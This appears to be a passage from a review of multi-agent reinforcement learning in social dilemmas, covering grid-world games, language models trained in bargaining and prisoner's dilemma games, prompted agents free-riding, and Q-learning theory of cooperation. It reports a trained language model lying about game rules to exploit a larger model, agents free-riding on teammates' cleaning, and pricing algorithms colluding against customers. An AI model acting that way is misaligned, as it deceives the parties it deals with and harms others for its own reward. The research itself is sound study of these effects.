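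### Gathering and Wolfpack

When cooperating and defecting are whole policies instead of single moves, one may be harder to learn than the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* studies this in two small grid worlds. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a while. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, but the shooter can collect all the apples while the other is gone. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

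Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the pixels around the agent. The researchers measured defection by how often players fired in Gathering and how often wolves hunted alone in Wolfpack. After 40 million training steps in Gathering, agents fired more if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents had no reason to fight and did not learn to. In Wolfpack, a larger team reward and a larger radius led to more joint hunting. Some wolves first found each other and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

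The researchers then kept the games the same and changed the learners:

| Change to the learner | Firing in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | more | more |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

Removing a rival benefits an agent only later, which is probably why agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more often. The effect of network size depended on which behaviour was harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes much more skill than collecting apples peacefully, so larger networks made the agents more aggressive. In Wolfpack, coordinating with the partner is the difficult part, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative.

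One could not have predicted this difference from the payoffs alone, because the researchers found Prisoner's Dilemmas in both games when they matched the learned policies against each other and estimated the four payoffs $R$, $T$, $P$ and $S$. However, the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of size in much larger models. Firing also measures conflict rather than welfare, because the other player can still collect the apples that a removed player misses.

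### Twelve agents in one orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* measured group outcomes directly. Twelve agents, again with independent deep Q-networks, shared an orchard in which apples grow back only near other apples:

| Apples left within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

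If agents pick an area bare, nothing grows there until the next episode. Suppose leaving one apple on its tree would let six more grow nearby over time. An agent alone in the orchard gives up one apple to gain six. Among twelve equally quick agents, an agent that leaves the apple can expect to get only half an apple in return, so it does better by eating the apple now. Consistent with this, an agent trained alone learned to harvest sustainably.

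To follow the group of twelve, the researchers defined four measures. Efficiency is the total reward per time step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For $N$ agents with returns $R_i$ it is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

Two agents with returns of 3 and 1 have an equality of 0.75. If one agent out of twelve gets all the reward, equality is 1/12. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. It is about 500 if they harvest steadily through a 1,000-step episode, but about 100 if they strip the orchard in the first 200 steps. The fourth measure, peace, is the average number of agents in play, which falls when agents tag each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps.

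Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were still clumsy, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents found no use for tagging and soon stopped. In the second phase, they became so good at finding apples that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, the twelve agents together collected fewer than half as many apples as at the start, when they had moved at random, even though each had become better at pursuing its own reward.

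After about 1,500 episodes, efficiency and sustainability began to recover, eventually rising slightly above their original levels. The recovery came from tagging rather than restraint. Tagging earned no direct reward, but agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. More tagging meant fewer agents harvesting at any one time, so the trees could regrow. Peace declined throughout this phase. In a comparison run without the tagging action, sustainability ended considerably lower. Tagging thus partly repaired the damage done by selfish harvesting. Late in training, tagging was the dominant strategy, even though the group did best when seven agents refrained from it.

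In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. This agent kept the others out of part of the map, harvested sustainably there and collected more than they did, while the others exhausted most of the remaining area. When all twelve could tag and walls made some areas easy to defend, the first agent to learn to guard an area took most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one area was more fertile than the others, the other agents never caught up. High efficiency can therefore come from a few agents controlling the resource.

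### Harvest and Clean Up

A standard benchmark called Harvest, or Commons Harvest, is based on this orchard's regrowth rule. Researchers often pair it with Clean Up, where apples grow only while a river is clean enough. The river keeps filling with waste and is away from the orchard, so an agent that cleans it has less time to pick apples. The apples that grow as a result go to whichever agent reaches them first.

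In Harvest, agents harm the group by picking too many apples, which any agent that learns to pick them quickly will do. In Clean Up, the harm comes from failing to clean, which may happen because nobody wants to or because nobody has discovered what cleaning does. A low total reward is therefore weaker evidence about the agents' incentives in Clean Up than in Harvest.

### Language models that learn by playing

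The agents in these early experiments knew nothing when they started, but a large language model has already learned from human writing, and further training has usually made it helpful and polite. It might therefore cooperate from the start and keep doing so. Piche and colleagues tested this by training language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers called the moves A and B and removed the game's name, since it had probably appeared in the models' training data. In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each player knows what every item is worth to both of them. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide coins, and each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1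 each to the other. Each player sends one message and then states how many coins it wants to keep.

If there are 10 coins and the players bid $p$ and $p'$, the first player gets

$$\frac{10\,p}{\max(10,\ p+p')}$$

A higher bid always brings more coins, so bidding 10 is the dominant strategy in a single round. If both players bid 10, each gets 5 coins, which are worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player with the losing hand bids 0 instead, the other player gets all 10 coins, worth 100. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so if both bid this way, each averages 50 per round.

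When its partner bids honestly in this way, a greedy player gains 5 in the rounds where it has the losing hand and costs its partner 50. Over many rounds, greed earns a player 2.5 more per round and costs the partner 25. The same holds if the partner is greedy. The externality is ten times the gain, so even a very small concern for the partner would be enough to make honest bidding worthwhile. The payoffs per round in the three games are:

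| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 0 and 5 | 1 each |
| Split No-Comm | about 128 each | 68.3 and 141.7 | 82.5 each |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 each | 25 and 52.5 | 27.5 each |

Training used a multi-agent version of GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm commonly used to train language models. The players play a group of complete games from the same random starting conditions, and the algorithm compares a player's return in each game with that player's average return in the others. It then makes the player more likely to produce the text it wrote in better-than-average games. Each player's update used only that player's rewards, and both players were copies of the same model.

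Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in the three games. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every model started with rewards above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the two bargaining games, only the Qwen models rose above that level before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models played badly at first and then went straight to greedy play. The evidence that training removes existing cooperation is therefore strongest for the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of the three games. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other which hand they held but still claimed all the coins.

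Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length instead of ten rounds. The fixed length could have explained the result, because a selfish player defects in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Its partner can foresee this and has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, with the algorithm otherwise unchanged. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum of 50. The greedy outcome was thus a matter of incentives rather than of ability, since the same training method could find the cooperative solution once the reward favoured it. But the cooperative agents had never met a selfish partner in training, and they did badly against one:

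| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward with own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward with own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a selfish partner, the cooperative agents earned 17.5, even less than the 25 a player would have earned by always bidding honestly.

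A larger model that has had no training in the game can be just as vulnerable. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. The same happened with GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, although the researchers ran this experiment only once. Both opponents ran with low reasoning effort, so they might have done better with higher effort.

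The last three rows of the table show agents trained with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method whose updates also account for how an agent's moves affect its partner. These agents mostly cooperated with each other and punished partners who did not. They lost only a little to selfish agents and took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new selfish learner against it, the learner learned to cooperate. Like GPT-OSS-120B's opponent, it maximised its own reward, but its partner retaliated, so selfish play no longer earned it more.

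Advantage Alignment did not always work. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the mean of 41.6 describes neither group well. With Olmo 3, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output, although the settings had not been adjusted for that model. The method also requires information about the partner's rewards during training, which competing companies might not share.

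### Models that only receive instructions

Many language-model agents never train in the environment where they act. They receive instructions in a prompt and rely on what they learned elsewhere. If such agents free-ride, the cause may be the instructions, habits from earlier training, or what they observe during the game. Their free-riding does not show how reinforcement learning on individual rewards would change their behavior.

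*OpenSocialJax* placed eight models in versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, they have to learn when each colour of apple is worth most. Five copies of one model played together for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and rules stayed the same between trials, and each agent carried over a record of its observations and a short list of lessons it had written. Every agent was told in its prompt that only the apples it ate itself would count towards its score.

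To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, the researchers calculated an effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the work. It is 5 if all five agents do the same amount and 1 if a single agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. This could have been a sensible division of labour, so the researchers also compared total cleaning and returns between the second and fifth trials. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept the river clean, and their returns held steady or rose. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and their returns fell, which suggests free-riding.

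The agents' notes show how this happened. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna run, an agent ate 39 apples without firing at waste or entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. Both wrote down what they had experienced, and the first concluded that going straight to the orchard had worked well. Each agent saw only its own score, so the first could not tell from its score that its apples depended on the other's work. Free-riding can therefore spread without weight updates, through a few lines of notes that agents write about their own rewards.

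In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive the longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other models. It also picked more of its apples at their most valuable stage, getting 0.84 points per apple against 0.73 for GPT-6-Sol. About half of its lead over GPT-6-Sol came from this better timing and half from eating more apples.

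Even these teams became less patient with experience. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and not as long in later ones. One agent noted, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." Its rivals were copies of itself, and almost all had reached the same conclusion. Each was right that the others wouldn't wait, so none had an incentive to wait, even though all would have gained if everyone had.

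When five different models shared an environment, how much one cooperative model could help the group depended on the type of dilemma. In OpenCleanup, where one willing agent can provide a public good for everyone, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after others had almost stopped, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. But Claude earned far less than it had among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, one agent's restraint cannot save the trees when the others are free to exhaust them, and Claude soon gave up trying to protect them.

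These findings come from three seeds per environment, each with its own map and hidden rules. They are good evidence that current models can fail in such games, but more runs could easily change the ranking of models with close scores.

### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported that models trained to reason at length before they answer are more likely to free-ride than ordinary ones. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members divided it equally. With all seven in one pool, a contributor gets back about 0.23 of every token it puts in, although the group gains 0.6. Agents could also join an institution whose members reward or punish each other. A reward costs the giver 1 token and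 adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, while a punishment costs 1 token and takes 3 away. Each agent earns 52 per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

The prompt included the rules but no goal for the agents, so the experiment measures the models' default behaviour. The table shows two of the four ordinary models and all the reasoning models. A free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

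| Model | Mean contribution | Free riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

None of the ordinary models had any free riders, and all four contributed more on average than any reasoning model. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters and presented it as a story. o1-mini's explanations often included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

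Higher contributions did not always lead to higher payoffs. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than the other reasoning models but earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. Contributions of that size should have earned each agent about 47.5. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, and agents at this setting punished almost as often as they rewarded, so the group lost more to enforcement than it gained from cooperating. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama-3.3-70B but earned more because it never punished anyone.

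The newer results in *OpenSocialJax* do not support a general link between reasoning and free-riding. Seven of its eight models reasoned before acting, and their behavior varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning, for example, while GPT-6-Sol cleaned less over time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the only model that ran without reasoning, was among the free riders. But one such model is too few to refute the link. The game also tests how well agents discover hidden rules, and its prompt gives them a selfish score that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left out, so the results are even less able to settle the question.

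Both studies mostly compare models that differ in size, developer and training as well as in reasoning. A cleaner test would give one model the same prompt with different amounts of reasoning. The comparison of the three versions of o3-mini comes closest. In a single run, their average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, while the share of free riders fell from 7% to 0% and then rose to 30%.

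## How can two selfish Q-learners end up cooperating?

Two Q-learners that each maximise only their own reward can learn to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although selfish training led to defection in many of these experiments. Repetition makes cooperation possible because a player's move can affect what its partner does later. Whether they learn to cooperate depends on where they start, how they explore and how much more reward good moves earn than bad ones.

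### What repetition changes

Suppose that the two players of the gift game keep meeting, with no known last round, and that one of them cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. As against tit-for-tat, its partner can earn 3 in every round, or 4 once and 1 from then on. With discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating is better if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} > 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

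which holds when $\gamma$ is above 1/3. If both players follow this strategy, neither can gain by changing its own, so permanent cooperation is an equilibrium outcome.

The folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play produces and that give each player more than it can secure on its own. In the gift game, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Both players average 3 in some equilibria, but other equilibria are lopsided. For example, player 1 could cooperate in every round and player 2 in only two rounds out of five, with both switching to permanent defection if either breaks the pattern. While they keep to this pattern, player 1 averages 1.2 and player 2 averages 3.6. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium, because cooperating with a partner who always defects lowers a player's payoff by 1 and doesn't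 change how the partner plays later.

Repeating a game can add bad equilibria even when cooperation is the dominant strategy. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) examines such a game, in which mutual cooperation also gives each player its highest possible reward. By the folk theorem, the repeated version has other equilibria, and any with different payoffs must be worse for at least one player.

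The folk theorem therefore describes what patient players could sustain, but does not predict what they will do. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, describes this line of theory as a search for strategies that work well, in which the theorist designs strategies to support a given level of cooperation. Q-learners' strategies instead come from their own updates, which can lead to one equilibrium or another, or to none.

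### Equilibria with one round of memory

A Q-learner that remembers only the previous round has four states (CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move first). For each state it keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. If it picks the action with the higher estimate, it has 16 possible policies. The table shows five of them and when each is an equilibrium of the gift game if both players use it. To count as an equilibrium here, a policy must choose the best move in every state, including states that arise only after a mistake.

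| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Equilibrium in the gift game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | for every $\gamma$ |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | if $\gamma$ > 1/3 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | if $\gamma$ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | only if $\gamma$ = 1/3 |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | never |

Bertrand and colleagues list always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov as the only symmetric equilibria of this kind. A player using Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and switches if its partner defected. Two Pavlov players therefore cooperate whenever they made the same move in the previous round.

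To find out when Pavlov is an equilibrium, suppose that both players have just cooperated and one considers defecting once. It would get $T$ instead of $R$ in this round. The moves would then differ, so both players would defect in the next round and get $P$. After that, both would cooperate again. The deviation therefore affects only two rounds, and cooperating is better if

$$R + \gamma R > T + \gamma P, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

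In the gift game, this is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Bertrand and colleagues state the same condition, but just below it they print a version with $T-P$ in the numerator. That must be a misprint, because it would require an impossible discount factor, above 1.5, in the gift game.

Tit-for-tat fails because the players have no good reason to carry out its punishment. If one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. The wronged player could end this by cooperating, and would then earn 3 every round instead of alternating between 4 and 0. Any player patient enough to cooperate in the first place would prefer this.

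Grim trigger needs less patience than Pavlov, but it recovers poorly from mistakes. Suppose each player makes the wrong move 5% of the time. Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation until both players cooperate by mistake in the same round. As a result, they both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds. Two Pavlov players usually return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, and both cooperate in about 82% of rounds.

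### From defection to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can start out defecting in every state and still learn Pavlov. Their simplest case has no exploration: the learners always choose the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of 0.6, three values in the gift game matter for the proof:

| Joint behaviour | Rewards from now on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1, 1, 1, … | 1/0.4 = 2.5 |
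| Both defect after CC and cooperate after DD | 1, 3, 1, 3, … | (1 + 0.6 × 3)/0.64 = 4.375 |
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, … | 3/0.4 = 7.5 |

The proof requires the estimate for cooperating after DD to start between 2.5 and 4.375, and the estimate for cooperating after CC to start between 4.375 and 7.5. The latter must also be higher than the estimate for defecting after DD. Let the learners start in state DD with a step size of 0.1 and these estimates:

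| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| After DD | 3.5 | 4 |
| After CC | 5 | 6 |

Defecting has the higher estimate in both states, so both players defect. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action taken, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection (DD) falls from 4 towards 2.5 while the estimate for cooperating stays at 3.5. After ten rounds, the estimate for defecting is slightly below 3.5, so both players try cooperating.

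They are now in state CC, where defecting still looks better. Under this lose-shift policy, they defect, return to DD, cooperate, and so on. Each time they defect after CC, they each get 1, and the estimate for this move falls from 6 towards 4.375. After six such moves it is about 4.9, below the 5 for cooperating. From then on both players cooperate in every round, and the estimate for cooperating after CC climbs towards 7.5. The estimates for states CD and DC have not changed, so the players would still defect there, which makes their policy Pavlov.

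If the estimate for cooperating after DD had started below 2.5, the players would never have tried cooperating then. If the estimate for cooperating after CC had started below 4.375, they could have alternated forever. The starting values are optimistic. Cooperating once with a partner who always defects brings 0 now and 2.5 from the next round on, which is worth 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 today, but the learner in the example starts with an estimate of 3.5. A learner that knew the true value would have kept defecting.

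Such optimism can come from experience with a different partner. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first running the algorithm with players that act at random. In the gift game, this gives estimates of 6.25 for defecting and 5.25 for cooperating in every state. These values fall outside the ranges in the proof, but if we work through the updates as before, the players still move from defection to lose-shift and then to Pavlov.

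The two players in this proof share one Q-table. They start in the same state and never explore, so they always make the same move, even when the table's preferred action changes. The learner therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never observes what happens if it defects alone. The states CD and DC, in which Pavlov punishes a defector, never occur, so their entries are left over from the initial policy of always defecting. Although Pavlov is an equilibrium, these players cooperate without having learned that defection is punished.

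A second theorem allows exploration. If the step size and the exploration rate are small enough, the players reach a cooperative policy with high probability. Cooperative policies here include lose-shift, although it earns only 2 per round in the gift game. The proof still depends on the shared table.

In the gift game, Pavlov itself can tolerate only a little exploration at this discount factor. Let $e$ be the probability that a player takes the action with the lower estimate. Cooperating after CC still costs 1. The benefit is a better chance of matching moves in the next state, so Pavlov remains an equilibrium only if

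$$0.6\,(1-2e)(2-6e) > 1$$

which requires $e$ to be below about 3.5%. The experiments of Bertrand and colleagues used a milder dilemma, with $R$ = 3.6, $T$ = 3.8, $P$ = 2 and $S$ = 1.8. There a player gains only 0.2 by defecting, and Pavlov needs a discount factor of just 0.125 without exploration. In 100 runs for each setting, smaller step sizes and less exploration made cooperation more likely.

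The researchers also replaced the table with a small neural network. The network first played against a random partner and then against itself, with a discount factor of 0.8 and an exploration rate that fell from 50% to 1%. The players started by defecting in every state and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. Unlike in the proof, the network first learned to cooperate after CD and stopped doing so only at the end. The five runs shown are evidence that reaching Pavlov does not depend on using a table. Because one network again played both sides, they provide little evidence about whether separate agents would reach it.

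### Does cooperation last if learning never stops?

The best-known objection to results of this kind is that agents may keep cooperating only because their exploration has faded and they no longer try anything else. Economists have simulated Q-learning sellers that cooperate at their customers' expense by keeping prices high, and that seem to punish a rival for cutting its price. In many of these simulations, the exploration rate falls towards zero. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) reports Abada and Lambin's argument that this fading is a main cause of the cooperation and that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of learning. The untested punishments in the shared-table proof show how a policy can contain a threat that no agent ever learned to use.

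Meylahn and Schäfer therefore kept the exploration rate and step size constant. They also gave each player its own Q-table. Each player has 16 policies, so there are 256 possible pairs, or strategy profiles, and the players never settle on one. For small step sizes, the researchers proved that the learners keep returning to every profile in which each player's policy is a best response to some policy, though not necessarily to its partner's. Because the learners never converge, Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time they spend in cooperative profiles.

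This share depends on how easily random fluctuations push the players out of each equilibrium. A policy changes when two estimates swap order in some state, which is more likely when the estimates are close. In the gift game with a discount factor of 0.6, a step size of 0.1 and exploration rare enough to ignore its effect on the values, cooperating after CC is worth 7.5 when two players have learned Pavlov. Defecting is worth 4 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.36 × 7.5 = 7.3, so the gap is only 0.2.

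Suppose one player now explores and defects while the other cooperates. The cooperator gets 0 and moves to state CD, which is worth 1 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 5.5. Its estimate for cooperating moves a tenth of the way from 7.5 towards 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.3, to 7.08. This is below the 7.3 it expects from defecting, so one exploratory move by its partner is enough to make it prefer defecting after mutual cooperation.

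Mutual defection is much harder to disturb. After both players defect (DD), defecting again is worth 2.5 and cooperating is worth 1.5. The estimate for cooperating rises only if both players happen to cooperate in the same round. This must happen four times to lift the estimate above 2.5, and each time a player cooperates alone in between, that player's estimate falls back towards 1.5.

Meylahn and Schäfer turned this idea into a prediction by comparing the smallest gap in each equilibrium. Without exploration, the smallest gap is $\gamma(R-P) - (T-R)$ for Pavlov and $P-S$ for always defect. Pavlov has the larger one if

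$$\gamma > \frac{T-R+P-S}{R-P}$$

The threshold rises with exploration. In the gift game, it is 1 even without exploration, so under this rule defection should dominate at every discount factor. If the gift were worth 5 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.5 without exploration and about 0.63 if players chose at random in 10% of rounds. For Pavlov to last, cooperation must be considerably more valuable than the equilibrium condition requires.

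The researchers tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten different starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. Its F1 scores were mostly between 0.85 and 0.95. An F1 score combines the share of a rule's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. The maximum is 1, and always predicting the same outcome would score at most 0.5 here. The rule did best, at around 0.95, in predicting whether the players would both defect in more than half of the rounds. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 in predicting whether they would both cooperate in more than half, because near the threshold one player cooperates while the other defects much of the time. The rule therefore predicts when learners escape constant defection, but not how fully they cooperate. The grim trigger strategy hardly ever appeared.

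The gaps also help to explain why no run led to cooperation in Bertrand and colleagues' milder dilemma when players took the lower-valued action 20% of the time. Exploring this often shrinks Pavlov's smallest gap from 0.76 to about 0.12, less than the 0.2 for always defect. Bertrand and colleagues instead attribute the result to Pavlov no longer being an equilibrium at this rate, but by their own formula it remains one up to about 25%.

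Expected SARSA, a related algorithm, shows a similar pattern. It resembles Q-learning, but it values the next state by averaging over the actions its policy might take there instead of assuming the best one. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a version that changes its policy gradually. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the speed of these changes does not affect which equilibria exist, but it can affect how often learners end up in each. Differences between Q-values again largely determine which equilibrium learners reach from a given starting point.

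Fluctuations can destroy cooperation, but they can also help it, because learners that start in mutual defection need some disturbance to leave it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that the randomness of learning itself can promote cooperation among Q-learners that update in batches. Bertrand and colleagues cite this work as evidence that their own result may extend to players with separate Q-tables, because such players switched between policies but mostly used Pavlov.

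These results answer the strongest version of the fading-exploration objection, because they show that Q-learners can spend most of their time in cooperative profiles even if they never stop exploring. But Meylahn and Schäfer's measurements describe the very long run. With the smallest step sizes and exploration rates they tried, even 200 million rounds were not always enough to make the results independent of the starting point. Agents in practice may play far fewer rounds, and their starting values could then matter more than the stability of any equilibrium.

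People playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma in laboratories also cooperate less reliably than the folk theorem allows. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) compared such experiments with simulated pairs of Q-learners under similar conditions and found that the cooperation rates of people and Q-learners consistently correlated above 0.8. Both groups need stronger incentives to cooperate than those that merely make cooperation an equilibrium, though this does not show that people learn by the same algorithm.

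### Cooperation without memory or punishment

Q-learners with no memory of the previous round cannot punish each other for defecting in it. Each has just two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and their only equilibrium is mutual defection. Yet Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two such learners with separate estimates and constant exploration can cooperate most of the time.

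In the gift game, it works like this:

1. While both players cooperate, each estimates the value of cooperating from rounds in which its partner cooperates too.
2. Occasionally a player explores by defecting and gets 4. Its estimate for defecting slowly rises until it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, and the player begins to defect regularly.
3. Its partner now gets 0 for cooperating and soon switches to defecting as well.
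4. Both get 1 per round, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for it still mostly reflect the earlier period of mutual cooperation. Before long, cooperating looks better again, and both return to it.

Two selfish Q-learners can end up cooperating through what Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Although the players explore independently, their estimates of each action's value move together, and each player compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Neither learns that defecting would earn it a higher reward whatever the other player does.

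They analysed the process with equations that describe many small, frequent updates, for two players with identical starting estimates. In the gift game, which is a rescaled case of their model, a cooperative outcome exists if players choose at random in less than about 42% of rounds. When they do so in 10% of rounds, the equations imply that both prefer to cooperate about 97% of the time and earn about 2.85 per round. Some starting estimates still lead to mutual defection. The discount factor does not affect the 42% limit, which confirms that this cooperation does not depend on concern about the future. For Pavlov, however, whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the discount factor.

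A small improvement to the algorithm removes the effect. After every round, each player also works out what its other action would have earned against the same move by its partner, and updates both estimates. In the gift game, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the difference between the estimates approaches 1 in favour of defecting, whatever the partner does. Both players then learn to defect, and the more accurate learning leaves them worse off, because their cooperation depended on an error in their estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that, in games where every player has a dominant strategy, learners that update all actions at the same speed learn to play it, provided that all players keep exploring.

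Constant exploration is therefore not enough to show that a threat of punishment sustains cooperation. Training a new selfish partner against a frozen player, as Piche and colleagues did, can show whether it does. If the frozen player uses Pavlov and the discount factor is above 1/2, the partner's best reply in the gift game is to cooperate, but the partner will learn to defect against a memoryless learner that was cooperating when its learning stopped. The two kinds of cooperation may look the same from the outside. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that spontaneous coupling is hard to distinguish from a cartel whose members punish suspected cheating but cannot observe each other perfectly.

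Cooperation between memoryless Q-learners can also be hard to restore once it breaks down. Compte describes long phases in which both players mostly defect, because a player gains from trying cooperation only if the other tries it at the same time. He therefore studied Q-learners that add a fixed bonus to their estimate for one action when choosing what to do. Each player sets its own bonus to maximise its long-run reward. A player that favours cooperation too strongly can be exploited, but a moderate bonus makes phases of mutual defection rarer and shorter. In the cases where ordinary Q-learners got stuck in defection, Compte found equilibria in which selfish players chose a bonus for cooperation and cooperated more than they would have without it.

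## Which populations and learning rules lead selfish agents to cooperate?

Most of the Q-learners described so far played with a single partner that learned the same way. Selfish learners may do better in a larger, more varied population, or with a learning rule that accounts for their partners' learning. Both approaches depend on how strongly partners respond to cooperation.

### When cooperating pays

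*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies agents that follow the gradient of their own average payoff in a repeated game. Each agent's strategy is to cooperate with probability $u$ after its partner cooperated and with probability $f$, its forgiveness, after its partner defected. The agent's reciprocity, $\rho = u - f$, is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that always cooperates or always defects.

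Suppose player 1 cooperates in a share $x_1$ of all rounds of the gift game. Player 2 then cooperates in a share $x_2 = f_2 + \rho_2 x_1$, and player 1's average payoff is

$$R_1 = 1 - x_1 + 3x_2 = 1 + 3f_2 + (3\rho_2 - 1)\,x_1$$

Repetition adds $3\rho_2$ to the one-round slope of −1, where $\rho_2$ is the partner's reciprocity. A selfish learner therefore gains by cooperating more if $\rho_2$ is above 1/3, which is the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection has a reciprocity of 0.5, so a selfish learner gains by cooperating with it. If the partner instead cooperates after 70% of defections, it is more generous, but its reciprocity falls to 0.2 and a selfish learner does better by defecting.

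### Why slow learners matter

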